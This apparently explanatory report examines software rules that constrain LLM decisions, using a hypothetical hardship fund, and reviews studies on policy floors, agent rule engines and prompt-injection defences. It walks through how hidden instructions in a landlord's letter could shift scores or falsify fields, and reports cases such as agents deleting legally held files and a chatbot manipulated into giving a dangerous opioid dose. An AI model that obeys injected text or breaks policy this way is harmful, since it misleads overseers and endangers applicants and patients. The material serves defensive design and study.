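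Forced outcomes can conflict, so the designer has to decide which takes precedence. *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports* describes software that forces the result to GREEN, the label for no concern, if a passage contains a phrase such as "no mass was seen", and to RED if it contains a term such as "abscess". When both match, GREEN takes precedence, because the designers wanted to prevent needless alarms from explicitly negative reports. A passage that rules out a mass but describes an abscess therefore comes out GREEN, even if the model proposed RED. This may suit an orthopaedic clinic with many negative reports, but unlike a floor, the rule can lower the urgency of a case.

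### The onboarding study

The study by Pacella and colleagues shows the effect of a floor on real model output. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic profiles of new employees, drawn from 50 help-desk tickets. For each profile, a model chose standard handling, enhanced handling or human approval. Company policy required human approval for anyone with high data access who was a manager, an executive or a contractor. High access alone, or contractor status alone, required enhanced handling. Under these rules, 43 of the 166 profiles needed human approval.

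The two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each had about eight billion parameters and ran on a personal computer. Their prompt listed the options and the employee's details but not the policy, so only the software could account for any improvement from the floor.

| Set-up | Accuracy on approval | Sensitive cases sent for approval | Needless referrals for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules without a model | 100% | 43 of 43 | 0 |
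| Qwen2.5 without the floor | 74.1% | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 without the floor | 94.0% | 43 of 43 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 100% | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 with the floor | 95.2% | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 chose enhanced handling for all 43 sensitive profiles, one level below the approval they needed. Its recall, the share of cases needing an outcome that receive it, was therefore zero. Its accuracy was still 74.1 per cent because the other 123 profiles did not need approval, so a program that never asked for approval would get the same score. Across all three options, Qwen2.5's choice matched the policy in only 11 per cent of cases.

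Llama 3.1 erred the other way. It referred every case that needed referral (100 per cent recall), but 81 per cent of the cases it referred needed it (precision). Two of its 43 correct referrals came from the fallback, after the model returned invalid output.

These failures are weaker evidence of disobedience than they seem. Neither model had seen the policy, so each had to decide without knowing the company's limit. *AgentPolicyForge* found that models break a policy far less often when it is in their prompt, and Qwen2.5 might also have done better that way. A designer can put the policy in the prompt and still keep the floor.

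The perfect recall with the floor follows from the proof. For the 43 sensitive profiles, the floor was the highest of the three levels, so the software could return a lower level only if it had a programming error. Those rows of the table therefore test the code. The floor cannot explain why Llama 3.1's needless referrals fell from ten to eight, because a floor never lowers a route. The drop is probably due to variation between runs, since the researchers ran Llama 3.1 three times without the floor and once with it.

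The study also cannot show whether the guarded system makes good decisions, because the floor and the correct answers both came from the company's policy. Suppose the policy omitted trainers who can export customer records. The answer key would list those trainers as needing no approval, the software would give the same answer, and the score would still be 100 per cent. To find such a gap, the company would need answers from people who judge the profiles without the rule, such as compliance auditors, which Pacella and colleagues recommend for future work.

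In one run with Qwen2.5, the floor changed 143 of the 166 routes, raising 43 from enhanced handling to human approval and 100 from standard to enhanced handling. The policy therefore determined most of the routes, and Pacella and colleagues accept that a plain rule would be enough for this one decision. They used it as a stress test for workflows in which the model also makes choices that policy leaves open, such as an employee's role profile.

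A fund whose floor changed 86 per cent of proposals should ask why it consults the model on that question. The model may lack information that the rule uses, which the fund can add to the prompt. Or the rule may already settle the question, in which case the fund doesn't need the model for it.

### Emergency rules in medicine

Some medical systems go further than a floor and stop the model altogether. *MAGR-TCM* (Lv, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a home consultation system for gynaecological complaints in traditional Chinese medicine. The system scans each message for danger signs such as "shock", "massive hemorrhage" and "severe pain". If it finds one, it stops all searching and reasoning and tells the patient to seek emergency care. Otherwise, the model might recommend a herbal formula to someone who is bleeding heavily.

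In a test with 30 cases, the block caught all ten emergencies and let all 20 routine cases through. Ten emergencies are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a block that missed a quarter of all emergencies would still catch ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. A word list can also miss an emergency described in other words, and it may stop someone who writes "no severe pain", because the system checks for negations only later. The three systems that Lv and colleagues used for comparison had no emergency block, so the test does not show whether a rule recognises emergencies better than a model asked to look for them.

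*DxDirector* adds a handover to a clinician. When its safety score turns red, the diagnostic model stops planning and gives the clinician a short card with the main complaint, the latest facts and the danger signs that matched. It does nothing more until the clinician acknowledges the card. The hardship fund has less reason to stop its agent, because asking ten more questions about an emergency does no harm if the case is already in the same-day queue.

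Current models may recognise clear emergencies without any such rule. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini and OpenEvidence, a medical information service, on 20 invented cases. Each prompt described a cancer patient with a new symptom and asked whether the patient could stay at home. Three consultants had agreed that 12 of the patients needed urgent assessment, five needed a review within 24 hours and three could look after themselves.

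All three models recommended urgent assessment for all 12 urgent patients. They made mistakes only on the other eight. OpenEvidence was too cautious in 20 per cent of all cases and not cautious enough in 10 per cent, compared with 15 and 5 per cent for ChatGPT and 20 and 5 per cent for Gemini. A rule requiring urgent assessment for urgent cases would have changed none of these answers.

A doctor wrote the cases from the symptom descriptions in a standard triage tool, so every danger sign was stated plainly. This made the cases easy in one respect, because real patients may play down a symptom or forget to mention it. The models could not ask the patient questions.

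*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found nearly the opposite with Japanese symptom descriptions. It analyzed 3,342 outputs from one model, 1,422 of them for cases with danger signs. The model handled mild cases cautiously but almost always recommended too low a level of care for urgent ones. Reducing the randomness of its answers made them more consistent but did not remove the error.

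The two studies used different models, prompts and languages, so they do not establish how often models miss emergencies. They do show that a designer cannot assume a rate. A floor prevents serious harm where the model is unreliable and has little downside otherwise.

### Rules for agents that act

An agent that books flights or runs code makes many decisions in a row, and a rule can check each one before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm (the response).

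Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent doing household tasks, some of them dangerous. Without rules, it completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 29 per cent of those that created a fire hazard. With rules, it completed no dangerous task in any of ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Rules also intercepted over 90 per cent of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results show that rules stop hazards somebody has foreseen.

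Rules can even help an agent finish its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a customer-service agent at a simulated airline whose booking software carried out any well-formed command, including those that policy forbade. In 78 per cent of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error. Four checks written in ordinary code raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

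Nearly all of the gain came from one rule. The researchers compared every blocked action with the correct solution of the task. The cancellation rule blocked 161 actions, all correctly, while the baggage rule blocked 42, of which 40 were mistakes. An average over all the rules would have hidden this difference, so an organisation has to check each rule separately.

Blocking a wrong action does not make the agent choose the right one. In one of the airline tasks, the same rule repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. The fund's rules avoid this problem because they determine where the case goes next instead of only rejecting a proposal.

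Reddy and colleagues also let an action through whenever a check crashed. That is reasonable in an experiment, where a faulty check would otherwise distort the results. If an emergency rule crashes at the fund, the case should go to same-day review, because nobody knows whether the case would have triggered the rule.

In *SOCpilot*, models from two providers planned responses to cyberattacks under the same written policy and broke it at different rates. A software check reduced both rates towards zero. But all the violations were of rules that required approval. The test cases never triggered the policy's other rules, so the results don't show that those work.

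*LATTICE* (Calboreanu, 2026) tested a rule engine on 4,000 sequences of actions planned by four families of models. The engine let no unsafe action through, but only because, at the setting tested, it let no action through automatically. The answer key also relied on the same attributes as the rules, a weakness the onboarding study shares.

Calboreanu's comparison system allowed an action when a confidence score was high enough, and it let through between 3 and 99.8 per cent of unsafe actions, depending on the model. A fund that waived its emergency rule whenever the model seemed confident would risk the same variation between models.

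### Correct decisions that lead to wrong ones

Handling one case correctly may lead a model to mishandle a later one. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave models a queue of ten requests, such as deleting ten old files. One file was under a legal hold, which forbids its deletion. The prompt did not state this rule, so the model had to infer it from the file's record. In half the trials, an earlier file had also been under a hold, but the legal department had lifted that hold, so deleting the file was correct.

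After that correct deletion, all 13 open-weight models in the study were more likely to delete the file that was still on hold. The share of trials without a violation fell from 94.5 to 47.1 per cent for the worst affected, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, and from 100 to 99.7 per cent for the least affected. An auditor checking the queue for the first mistake would find none before the violation itself.

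The models seem to have copied their earlier action instead of checking the new file. When the researchers wrote each file's status next to it, the effect fell by at least 87 per cent in every model they tested. They point out that a system with access to the true status could block the deletion. They also trained the effect out of most of the models, but an organisation that buys its model from a provider may not be able to do that.

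The main experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models. The fund can still easily prevent one case from influencing the next by starting a new conversation for each applicant. Otherwise, a correctly approved payment to a family whose boiler had just been repaired might influence the next case, where the boiler is still broken. The emergency rule does not have this problem, because the software applies it to one record at a time.

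A written rule also gives the same answer each time a request is repeated, whereas a model may not. When the researchers sent the same request in ten new sessions, the most affected model deleted or released the forbidden item at least once in about three-quarters of the cases.

### From a written policy to a working rule

Few written policies are precise enough for software to apply. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions that 64 software projects give to their coding agents. Of 1,127 policies that software could in principle enforce, only 26.4 per cent included all the information needed to enforce them. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, does not identify the command that runs the tests. Similarly, before anyone can program the fund's emergency rule, the fund has to decide whether "medically dependent" covers a home dialysis machine,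 or insulin that must stay in a fridge.

A model can draft the rules, but its drafts need checking. In the AgentSpec study, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote rules for the household agent with a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. The rules seldom intervened wrongly but missed almost three in ten hazards, which is the worse kind of error for an emergency rule.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) looks more closely at how drafted rules fail. In its system, a model turns each sentence of a policy into a rule, and ordinary software then inspects the result. Of the rules drafted from a simulated airline's policy, 37 per cent could not work as written, compared with 13 per cent for a simulated shop. One policy sentence required the agent to verify a customer's identity before doing anything else. The drafted rule blocked every tool until then, including the two that verify identity,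 so no conversation could have got past the first step. Another draft required the customer's approval before the agent could even look up a flight.

Some faulty rules run without any technical problem. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness." A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed this and wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to records of earlier successful conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

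The repaired rules cut the share of account changes that broke policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent at the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent at the shop. The agent completed at least as many tasks as it did without the rules. At the airline, it made 116 changes with the rules and 353 without them, so part of the effect was that it changed far fewer bookings.

Yu and colleagues also point out that the form of a rule affects what happens when a fact is missing. If nobody has recorded *X*, a rule of the form "block this if *X* is true" lets the action through, while "block this until *X* is true" stops it, even though the two can express the same policy.

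The fund's emergency rule has the first form. If an applicant answers evasively about the heating and the agent marks the answer "unclear", the rule does not apply, and the family loses its protection because the fund lacks information. The fund can fix this by reversing the condition, so that a case skips same-day review only if the record shows that the home has food and heat, or that nobody vulnerable lives there. An unclear answer then counts as a possible emergency, which leads to some unnecessary same-day reviews.

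### When the model supplies the facts

Reversing the condition does not help when the record is complete but wrong. The onboarding study avoided this problem by using only fields that the company had already checked. The fund cannot do the same because its agent supplies the facts for the emergency rule.

Suppose a landlord's letter says that an engineer "attended on Tuesday", but the engineer found that a part was missing and left without fixing the heating. The agent wrongly infers from the letter that the heating works and records "heating: yes", so the emergency rule does not apply. Because of the same error, it also scores the urgency as low and proposes automatic payment. The rule was supposed to correct the model's judgement, but it fails here because it relies on the same misreading.

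Suppose the model alone would assign too low a route to 20 per cent of the 80 emergency cases in a month, so that the fund misses 16. Suppose also that the agent misreads the facts for the emergency rule in 5 per cent of the 80 cases, which is 4, and assigns too low a route to 90 per cent of those 4.

| Average per month | Facts read correctly | Facts misread | All emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
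| Emergency cases | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Missed by the model alone | 12.4 | 3.6 | 16 |
| Missed with the floor | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The floor catches every miss among the 76 cases with correct facts and none among the other 4. The general formula is

missed cases = *N* × P(misread) × P(route too low, given misread)

where *N* is the number of emergency cases. Here it gives 80 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 3.6.

A designer who treated the two kinds of error as independent would use the model's overall rate of 20 per cent instead of the 90 per cent. The result, 80 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.8, is too low by a factor of four and a half. The fund would expect to miss about 10 emergencies a year but would actually miss about 43.

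The floor is still well worth having, since it prevents 12.4 of the 16 misses. Better judgement about correctly read cases would not reduce the remaining 3.6, because the floor already catches every mistake in those cases, but halving the rate of misreading would reduce them to 1.8.

A second source for the same facts can prevent more misses. The fund could add a tick-box question about heating to the application form and apply the emergency rule if either the form or the agent's reading indicates an emergency. If the form is right in three of the four misread cases, the rule protects all but one of them, and the expected number of misses falls to 0.9.

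The fund should not estimate that benefit by multiplying the form's error rate by the agent's, because both will sometimes be wrong about the same applicant. Someone who is ashamed of having no heating, for example, may tick the wrong box and also answer vaguely in the interview. Staff can measure how often this happens by counting the cases in a sample of past emergency files where both were wrong. That count covers honest mistakes, but applicants can also falsify a field, and a floor computed from that field then gives no protection.

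## What injected instructions can and cannot change

The files the hardship fund's agent reads come from people with an interest in the outcome. A landlord's letter may contain false facts, a prompt injection or both. The fund's controls block some effects of injected text completely but do little to prevent others.

### One letter's path through the fund

A tenant asks for 480 to replace a boiler and uploads a letter from the landlord. The file contains instructions to the model that a person looking at the page would probably miss. The instructions are to give the highest scores, record that the home has heat, propose automatic payment, send the money to a different bank account and ask the tenant for a password. The tenant, the landlord or a paid adviser who prepares applications for several people may have added them. Suppose the model follows them all.

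1. Software stores the file. No model has read it yet, so nothing happens.
2. The agent reads the file and records "heating: yes". It cannot ask for the password, because the graph has no move from the documents back to the interview, and the interview shows only approved wordings.
3. The agent gives the application three scores of 4 and proposes automatic payment. These values fit the schema. The supporting quotes also pass their check, because they do occur in the file.
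4. Software applies the rules. The amount on the form is below 500, so the amount rule has no effect. The emergency rule reads "heating: yes" and has no effect either.
5. The payment software takes the account number from the application form. The agent's output has no field for an account, so the number in the letter goes nowhere.

The fund therefore pays 480 to the applicant's own account without anyone looking at the case. If the tenant wrote the passage, they probably cared only about getting this payment.

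| What injected text attempts | Can it succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add an action, such as writing to the landlord | No | The graph has no such step |
| Pay another account | No | Software reads the account from the form |
| Ask an unapproved question | No | Software shows only approved wordings |
| Steer a permitted branch | Yes | The agent proposes the route and can hand a case over |
| Shift a score | Yes | A 4 is as valid as a 1 |
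| Falsify a field that a rule reads | Yes | The agent extracts the facts for the emergency rule |
| Place misleading text before a reviewer | Yes | The caseworker sees the letter and the agent's quotes |

The three refusals hold even if the model follows the injected instructions completely, provided the software is correct. A developer who later adds a "payment details" field to the agent's output, perhaps to save staff typing, would remove the second refusal.

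The amount rule also limits the loss. One manipulated application can obtain at most 500 without review, so 20 in a month could cost the fund at most 10,000. The rule does not limit harm to applicants. A landlord who wants to suppress a complaint could add text that makes the model record working heating and low urgency, leaving a family without heating. The heating tick-box on the application form helps because the landlord does not fill in the form.

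### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that a model may obey any instruction it reads. They want designers to ensure that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action after a model reads it. Their patterns achieve this by giving up general-purpose agents. They support the patterns with ten design studies rather than measured attack rates.

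In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one action from a fixed list and never sees what the action returns. A shop's chatbot might choose between showing the customer's last order and opening the page for changing a password. Text in the order record therefore cannot influence the model. A manipulated request can still select the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for the person asking.

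The plan-then-execute pattern lets an agent read tool results but fixes its actions beforehand. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, the assistant first writes a plan with two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the manager's address. Software opens the calendar only after the plan is written. An instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change what the email contains.

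The dual-model pattern splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. Suppose a task requires an email address from a document:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address.
2. The quarantined model returns it, and software stores it under a name such as VAR1.
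3. The privileged model writes a command that sends a message to VAR1, without seeing the address.
4. Software inserts the real address when it runs the command.

An instruction in the document never reaches the planner, but the quarantined model may still return the wrong address, which the software will then use.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea. The privileged model writes a whole program for the task, and software runs it while tracking where each value came from. A policy can then forbid sending a value from a private file to an outsider.

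*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such systems formally and finds, as in the table above, that an injection cannot add a call to a fixed plan but can make the plan use a wrong answer. Tracking values does not always prevent leaks. If the program chooses a branch based on an answer about private notes, someone who can see which branch ran may learn what the notes contain, even though no private value was sent. The hardship fund would have this problem if it emailed landlords only in certain cases, but its graph includes no messages to third parties.

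Most of this research aims to protect a trustworthy user whose assistant reads other people's documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that plan-then-execute gives no protection against injections in the user's own request. At the fund, the user is the applicant, so the plan can't come from the interview or the letters. The fund writes the plan itself, as the action graph, before anyone applies.

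When nobody can write the plan in advance, software can learn what normal runs look like. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where each argument of an action came from and passes the action through up to three checks. A classifier trained on earlier runs allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. An ambiguous action goes ahead if its sensitive values are on a list of known values and came from trusted sources. A second model compares any action still undecided with the user's request. The defence intercepts only actions, and the paper excludes injections that only make a summary wrong. It would stop a payment to a stranger, but it would not stop a letter from changing a score of 1 to a 4, because giving a score is not an action it can intercept.

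### What the defences stop and what they cost

Researchers usually measure these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking in which some of the material contains planted instructions. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The results below come from different attacks and models, so only rows from the same source can be compared directly. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly generated cases with one recent model. *AutoDojo* (2026) searches for new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set, and *CapLite* (2026) focuses on small models.

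| Defence | Source and test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *The Devil is in the Context*, generated cases | 17.5% | Not reported |
| CaMeL | The same cases | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, an input filter | The same cases | 7.5% | 90% |
| A DeBERTa classifier | The same cases | 7.5% | 40% |
| PIGuard, an input filter | *AutoDojo*, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 8.2% | 54.4%, against 89.5% without it |
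| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | *CapLite*, AgentDojo, average of eight models | 13.0% | 47.6% |
| Agent-Sentry | Sequeira and Iqbal, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 5.7% of those that otherwise succeed | 95.1% of benign runs allowed |

CaMeL let through the fewest attacks in its comparison but completed the least work. The sample seems small, since every figure from these cases is a multiple of 2.5 per cent. That would fit 40 cases, with one successful attack against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. The difference in attacks could easily be due to chance, but the gap in completed work is much too large for that. None of the attacks in an older set of cases succeeded, with or without a defence, so a test on those alone would have made every option look completely secure.

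PIGuard's results show the same weakness of fixed tests. The filter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to zero, but *AutoDojo* found attacks that worked against it in 8.2 per cent of cases, a higher rate than the standard attack achieved with no defence. PIGuard also reduced task completion by 35.1 percentage points.

Part of CaMeL's loss arises because, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, its privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's reply before seeing one, so it needs a description of every reply in advance. An ordinary agent reads the reply and adapts. Developers can write these descriptions once for each tool, but they cannot plan ahead in this way for a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a result from AgentDyn in which CaMeL completed no open-ended tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) also finds that nearly all defences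 with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggle on its tasks.

The hardship fund can avoid most of this drawback because its forms, 14 questions and ten output fields are known before anyone applies, and a case that fits none of them goes to a caseworker. Strict separation suits such a fund much better than a personal assistant.

*AutoDojo* also gives some evidence that narrowing the agent's choices helps by itself. On banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, 23.2 per cent where the request was partly specified and 13.9 per cent where it was fully specified. The groups are small, but the order was broadly the same in other settings. The fund never gives its agent an instruction like "do what the letter asks", which would give the letter's author a lot of power over what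 the agent does. However, some attacks succeeded even when the request was fully specified.

### Free text between steps

The separation fails if one model can pass free text to the next. In *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI advises developers to pass only fixed fields between steps, such as a choice from a list, because an injection often works by making a model produce unexpected text that a later step reads. OpenAI also warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages, which take precedence over the user's. Even an applicant's name can be a problem if the fund copies it from a free-text box into a developer message.

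The fund's design has two such channels, the notes the agent writes before scoring and the quotes it returns with the scores. Both can carry injected text from the letter. If another model later reads the notes to check the scores, the letter's author can use them to address that model too.

Software should therefore delete the notes before the next model call and keep the quotes only for the caseworker and the code that checks them. This is an example of what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimisation, which removes text from the model's input as soon as the system has taken what it needs.

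Fixed fields can leave out useful information, since a caseworker's most useful clue may be a remark that fits none of them. Some judgements need the whole letter, so the fund can let a quarantined model read it and return only the answers to the four narrow questions about urgency. An injection can still change an answer, but it cannot pass the next step an argument for making an exception for this applicant. OpenAI says that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk without removing it. Some risk remains here because the system's possible outputs still include "pay automatically".

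### Wrong answers that look normal

In most injection tests, the attacker wants something obviously unrelated to the task. At the fund, a schema already prevents most such outcomes. An attacker can still seek an output that looks like ordinary work, such as a slightly higher score, and models resist these changes less well.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, built a benchmark called NTBench to measure the difference. In their example, an assistant writes an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. One attacker wants the assistant to print a single unrelated word instead, and another wants the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The researchers took legitimate tasks from existing datasets, had a model propose harmful or incorrect variations on a good answer, and used human validation to check that the variations were wrong. They gave each attack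 set three attempts and counted a success if at least one worked. They excluded mistakes that the model also made without an injection.

For all seven models, attacks aimed at nearby answers succeeded more often than attacks aimed at fixed, unrelated ones. On language tasks, the success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher when the attacks aimed at incorrect answers. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, 3.2 per cent of the unrelated attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7 per cent of those aimed at incorrect answers. The attack generator had the advantage of seeing a correct answer to each task, so these percentages are not forecasts for any real workflow. They do show that a supplier's low injection rate is poor evidence of resistance to score manipulation, which the fund has to measure separately.

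Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about CVs. If one model reads many CVs together, hidden text in one can make the model favour that applicant or mark down the others. In their safer design, a separate model reads each CV and returns only fixed fields or scores, which software uses to rank the applicants. One applicant can no longer affect another's assessment, but hidden text can still make the model report more years of experience than the CV supports. The hardship fund starts a new conversation for each applicant, which gives the same protection.

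#### Financial decisions

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of attacks on business records instead of on text. It includes 31 simulated financial workflows, with databases that agents can change, and 107 weaknesses derived from real regulatory cases. Its 856 attacks apply eight techniques to each weakness. An attack succeeds if it triggers the weakness, for example by obtaining an approval that the rules forbid.

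The attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 per cent for Qwen3-Max. An attacker who could try all eight techniques would succeed against 26.2 per cent of the weaknesses with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86.0 per cent with Qwen3-Max. Only a quarter of the attacks were prompt injections by the benchmark's classification, and the rest included role-play and emotional pressure, so the averages do not measure injection alone. Attacks that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.5 per cent with Qwen3-Max. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better, but the difference between suppliers was large.

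Yang and colleagues suggest that workflows relying on judgement are easier to manipulate. In nine of the ten models, attacks on insurance services succeeded more often than attacks on credit and lending. For Qwen3-Max, the rates were 65.2 and 41.3 per cent. They attribute the difference to the exceptions and urgent claims in insurance, whereas lending usually follows numerical thresholds. This is plausible, and if it is right, the fund's urgency score is a more attractive target than its amount rule. But the benchmark's appendix lists an insurance claim reviewer and an investment adviser among the seven credit scenarios, so the comparison does not cleanly separate rule-based decisions from discretionary ones.

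The same study tested three guard models, which check inputs and flag those they classify as attacks. LLaMA Guard 4 detected the most, flagging 61.1 per cent of attacks, but it also flagged 29.9 per cent of legitimate requests. If 20 of the fund's 1,000 monthly applications contained an attack, a guard with those rates would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag 293 legitimate applications, so only one flag in 25 would be correct.

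#### Interviews

A guard performed much better in *CoMAI* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an interview system for university admissions. A state machine connects four model-based agents, which ask questions, screen answers for attacks, score them and write a report. The scoring agent receives an answer only after the screening agent has approved it, and never sees the candidate's CV. CoMAI resisted every attack in a test of more than 500 adversarial samples. A single agent that did all the work with the same kind of model, GPT-5-mini, resisted 81.6 per cent, and two publicly available AI interviewers resisted 28 and 0 per cent.

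This is good evidence for giving the screening to a separate component. It does not show that the state machine stopped the attacks, because the single agent lacked both the state machine and the screener. Even with no failures in 500 tests, the true failure rate for attacks of the same kind could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and a new kind of attack could succeed much more often. The defence rate also covers only attacks, so it does not measure how often the screener stops honest candidates.

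That omission matters because CoMAI can give a suspicious answer the lowest score or end the interview. A nervous applicant who writes "please ignore what I said before" is correcting a mistake. The fund should send a flagged case to a caseworker without changing its scores.

### Lies that contain no instruction

A forged letter stating that the boiler failed on Tuesday can mislead the model without hidden text. The model reads and quotes the letter accurately, then draws the conclusion that would follow if the letter were true. No schema or injection filter can detect the lie, because the model is behaving correctly.

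Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, treat this as a separate route to a harmful action. An agent may act because it followed an instruction, or because it believed a false fact that made the action seem permitted. The second can also happen by accident, when the model misreads a page. Their remedy is that the model's own text never counts as evidence. It works as follows:

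1. The model proposes an action.
2. A written list gives the facts that must be true before that action.
3. Separate tools check each fact, for example by reading the text on the screen or identifying where a passage came from.
4. Ordinary code allows the action if every fact has the required evidence. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks a person.

Zhang and colleagues observed no unsafe action in 200 complete tasks or in 120 browser tasks, though the true rates could be as high as 2.7 and 4.3 per cent respectively. When they removed the requirement that different sources agree, 40 per cent of the attacks based on false beliefs got through. When they used a GPT-5.4 judge instead, the five versions they tested let through between 79 and 99 per cent of unsafe actions.

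Their guarantee has the form of a bound. The probability that an unsupported claim gets an action approved is at most

δ(list) + δ(software) + Σ ε(*p*)

where δ(list) is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, δ(software) is the chance of a way around the check, and ε(*p*) is the chance that a tool wrongly confirms an unsupported fact *p*. Suppose the fund requires proof of a tenancy and of a repair bill before it pays automatically. If the list is incomplete in 1 per cent of cases, the software has no faults and the check on bills wrongly confirms 3 per cent of false ones, an applicant with a real tenancy and a false bill gets through at most 4 per cent of the time.

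The fund's protection depends on what the checking tool looks at. A program that rereads the bill can confirm that it shows an amount of 480, but not that anyone repaired a boiler. Payments need the rule given in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly: a model may extract an amount from an email, but software should compare it with the balance in the organisation's own accounts, whatever is written in the email.

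*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2026) applies a similar distinction to individual parts of an action. In its example, the user wants to pay account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but only the user or the system's owner can authorise the recipient. PROVISO learns this distinction from past outcomes, whereas the fund can write it as a rule because it has only one kind of payment.

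The fund can check many of an applicant's claims against records that the applicant does not control. The residents' register shows who lives at an address. A court can confirm an eviction date, and a heating company can confirm an engineer's visit. Staff should find the company's telephone number in a public register, since a forger can print any number on a letterhead. But the most recent fact may have no record, since no register lists the homes that lost their heating last night.

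Trusted records also need maintenance. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that let text from an ordinary web form make the agent send customer data to an outside site. According to the O'Reilly article, the existing limit did not help because the site's address was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The address's registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

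A sensible rule for the fund is that an applicant's documents alone can add review but cannot remove it. An unverified letter about a child in an unheated flat would get a same-day call from a caseworker, because a false alarm takes up only some staff time. Automatic payment would also require a match with an independent record. This rule would have stopped the tenant's 480 from going out unseen, whether the letter's author used an injection or lied. It would also mean fewer automatic payments, perhaps far fewer, and people could still jump the queue by inventing emergencies.

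### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing such limits on real patients. Under an agreement that relaxes some state rules, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. Patients confirm their identity with a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and a chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in their medical history. The system verifies the prescription in a national pharmacy database and transfers difficult requests to a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

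The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot issue a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Its list of about 190 common medicines excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal.

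In March 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous medical information, including a tripled dose of a strong opioid. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) notes that Mindgard tested the public chatbot and not the Utah programme. Mindgard argued that the weakness could affect refill recommendations or medical summaries if other safeguards failed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that controlled drugs are excluded whatever appears in a conversation, and told MedCity News (2026) that the unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription".

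Pavelle's reply is convincing about the opioid, because if software checks the medicine against a fixed list, no conversation can add an excluded drug to that list. The reply is weaker for medicines already on the list, since the patient's answers help determine whether the system renews them or calls a doctor. A manipulated summary could also mislead the doctor who authorises the renewal. Nobody has published how often either problem occurs in the Utah system, so the Mindgard test does not show whether the danger there is real.

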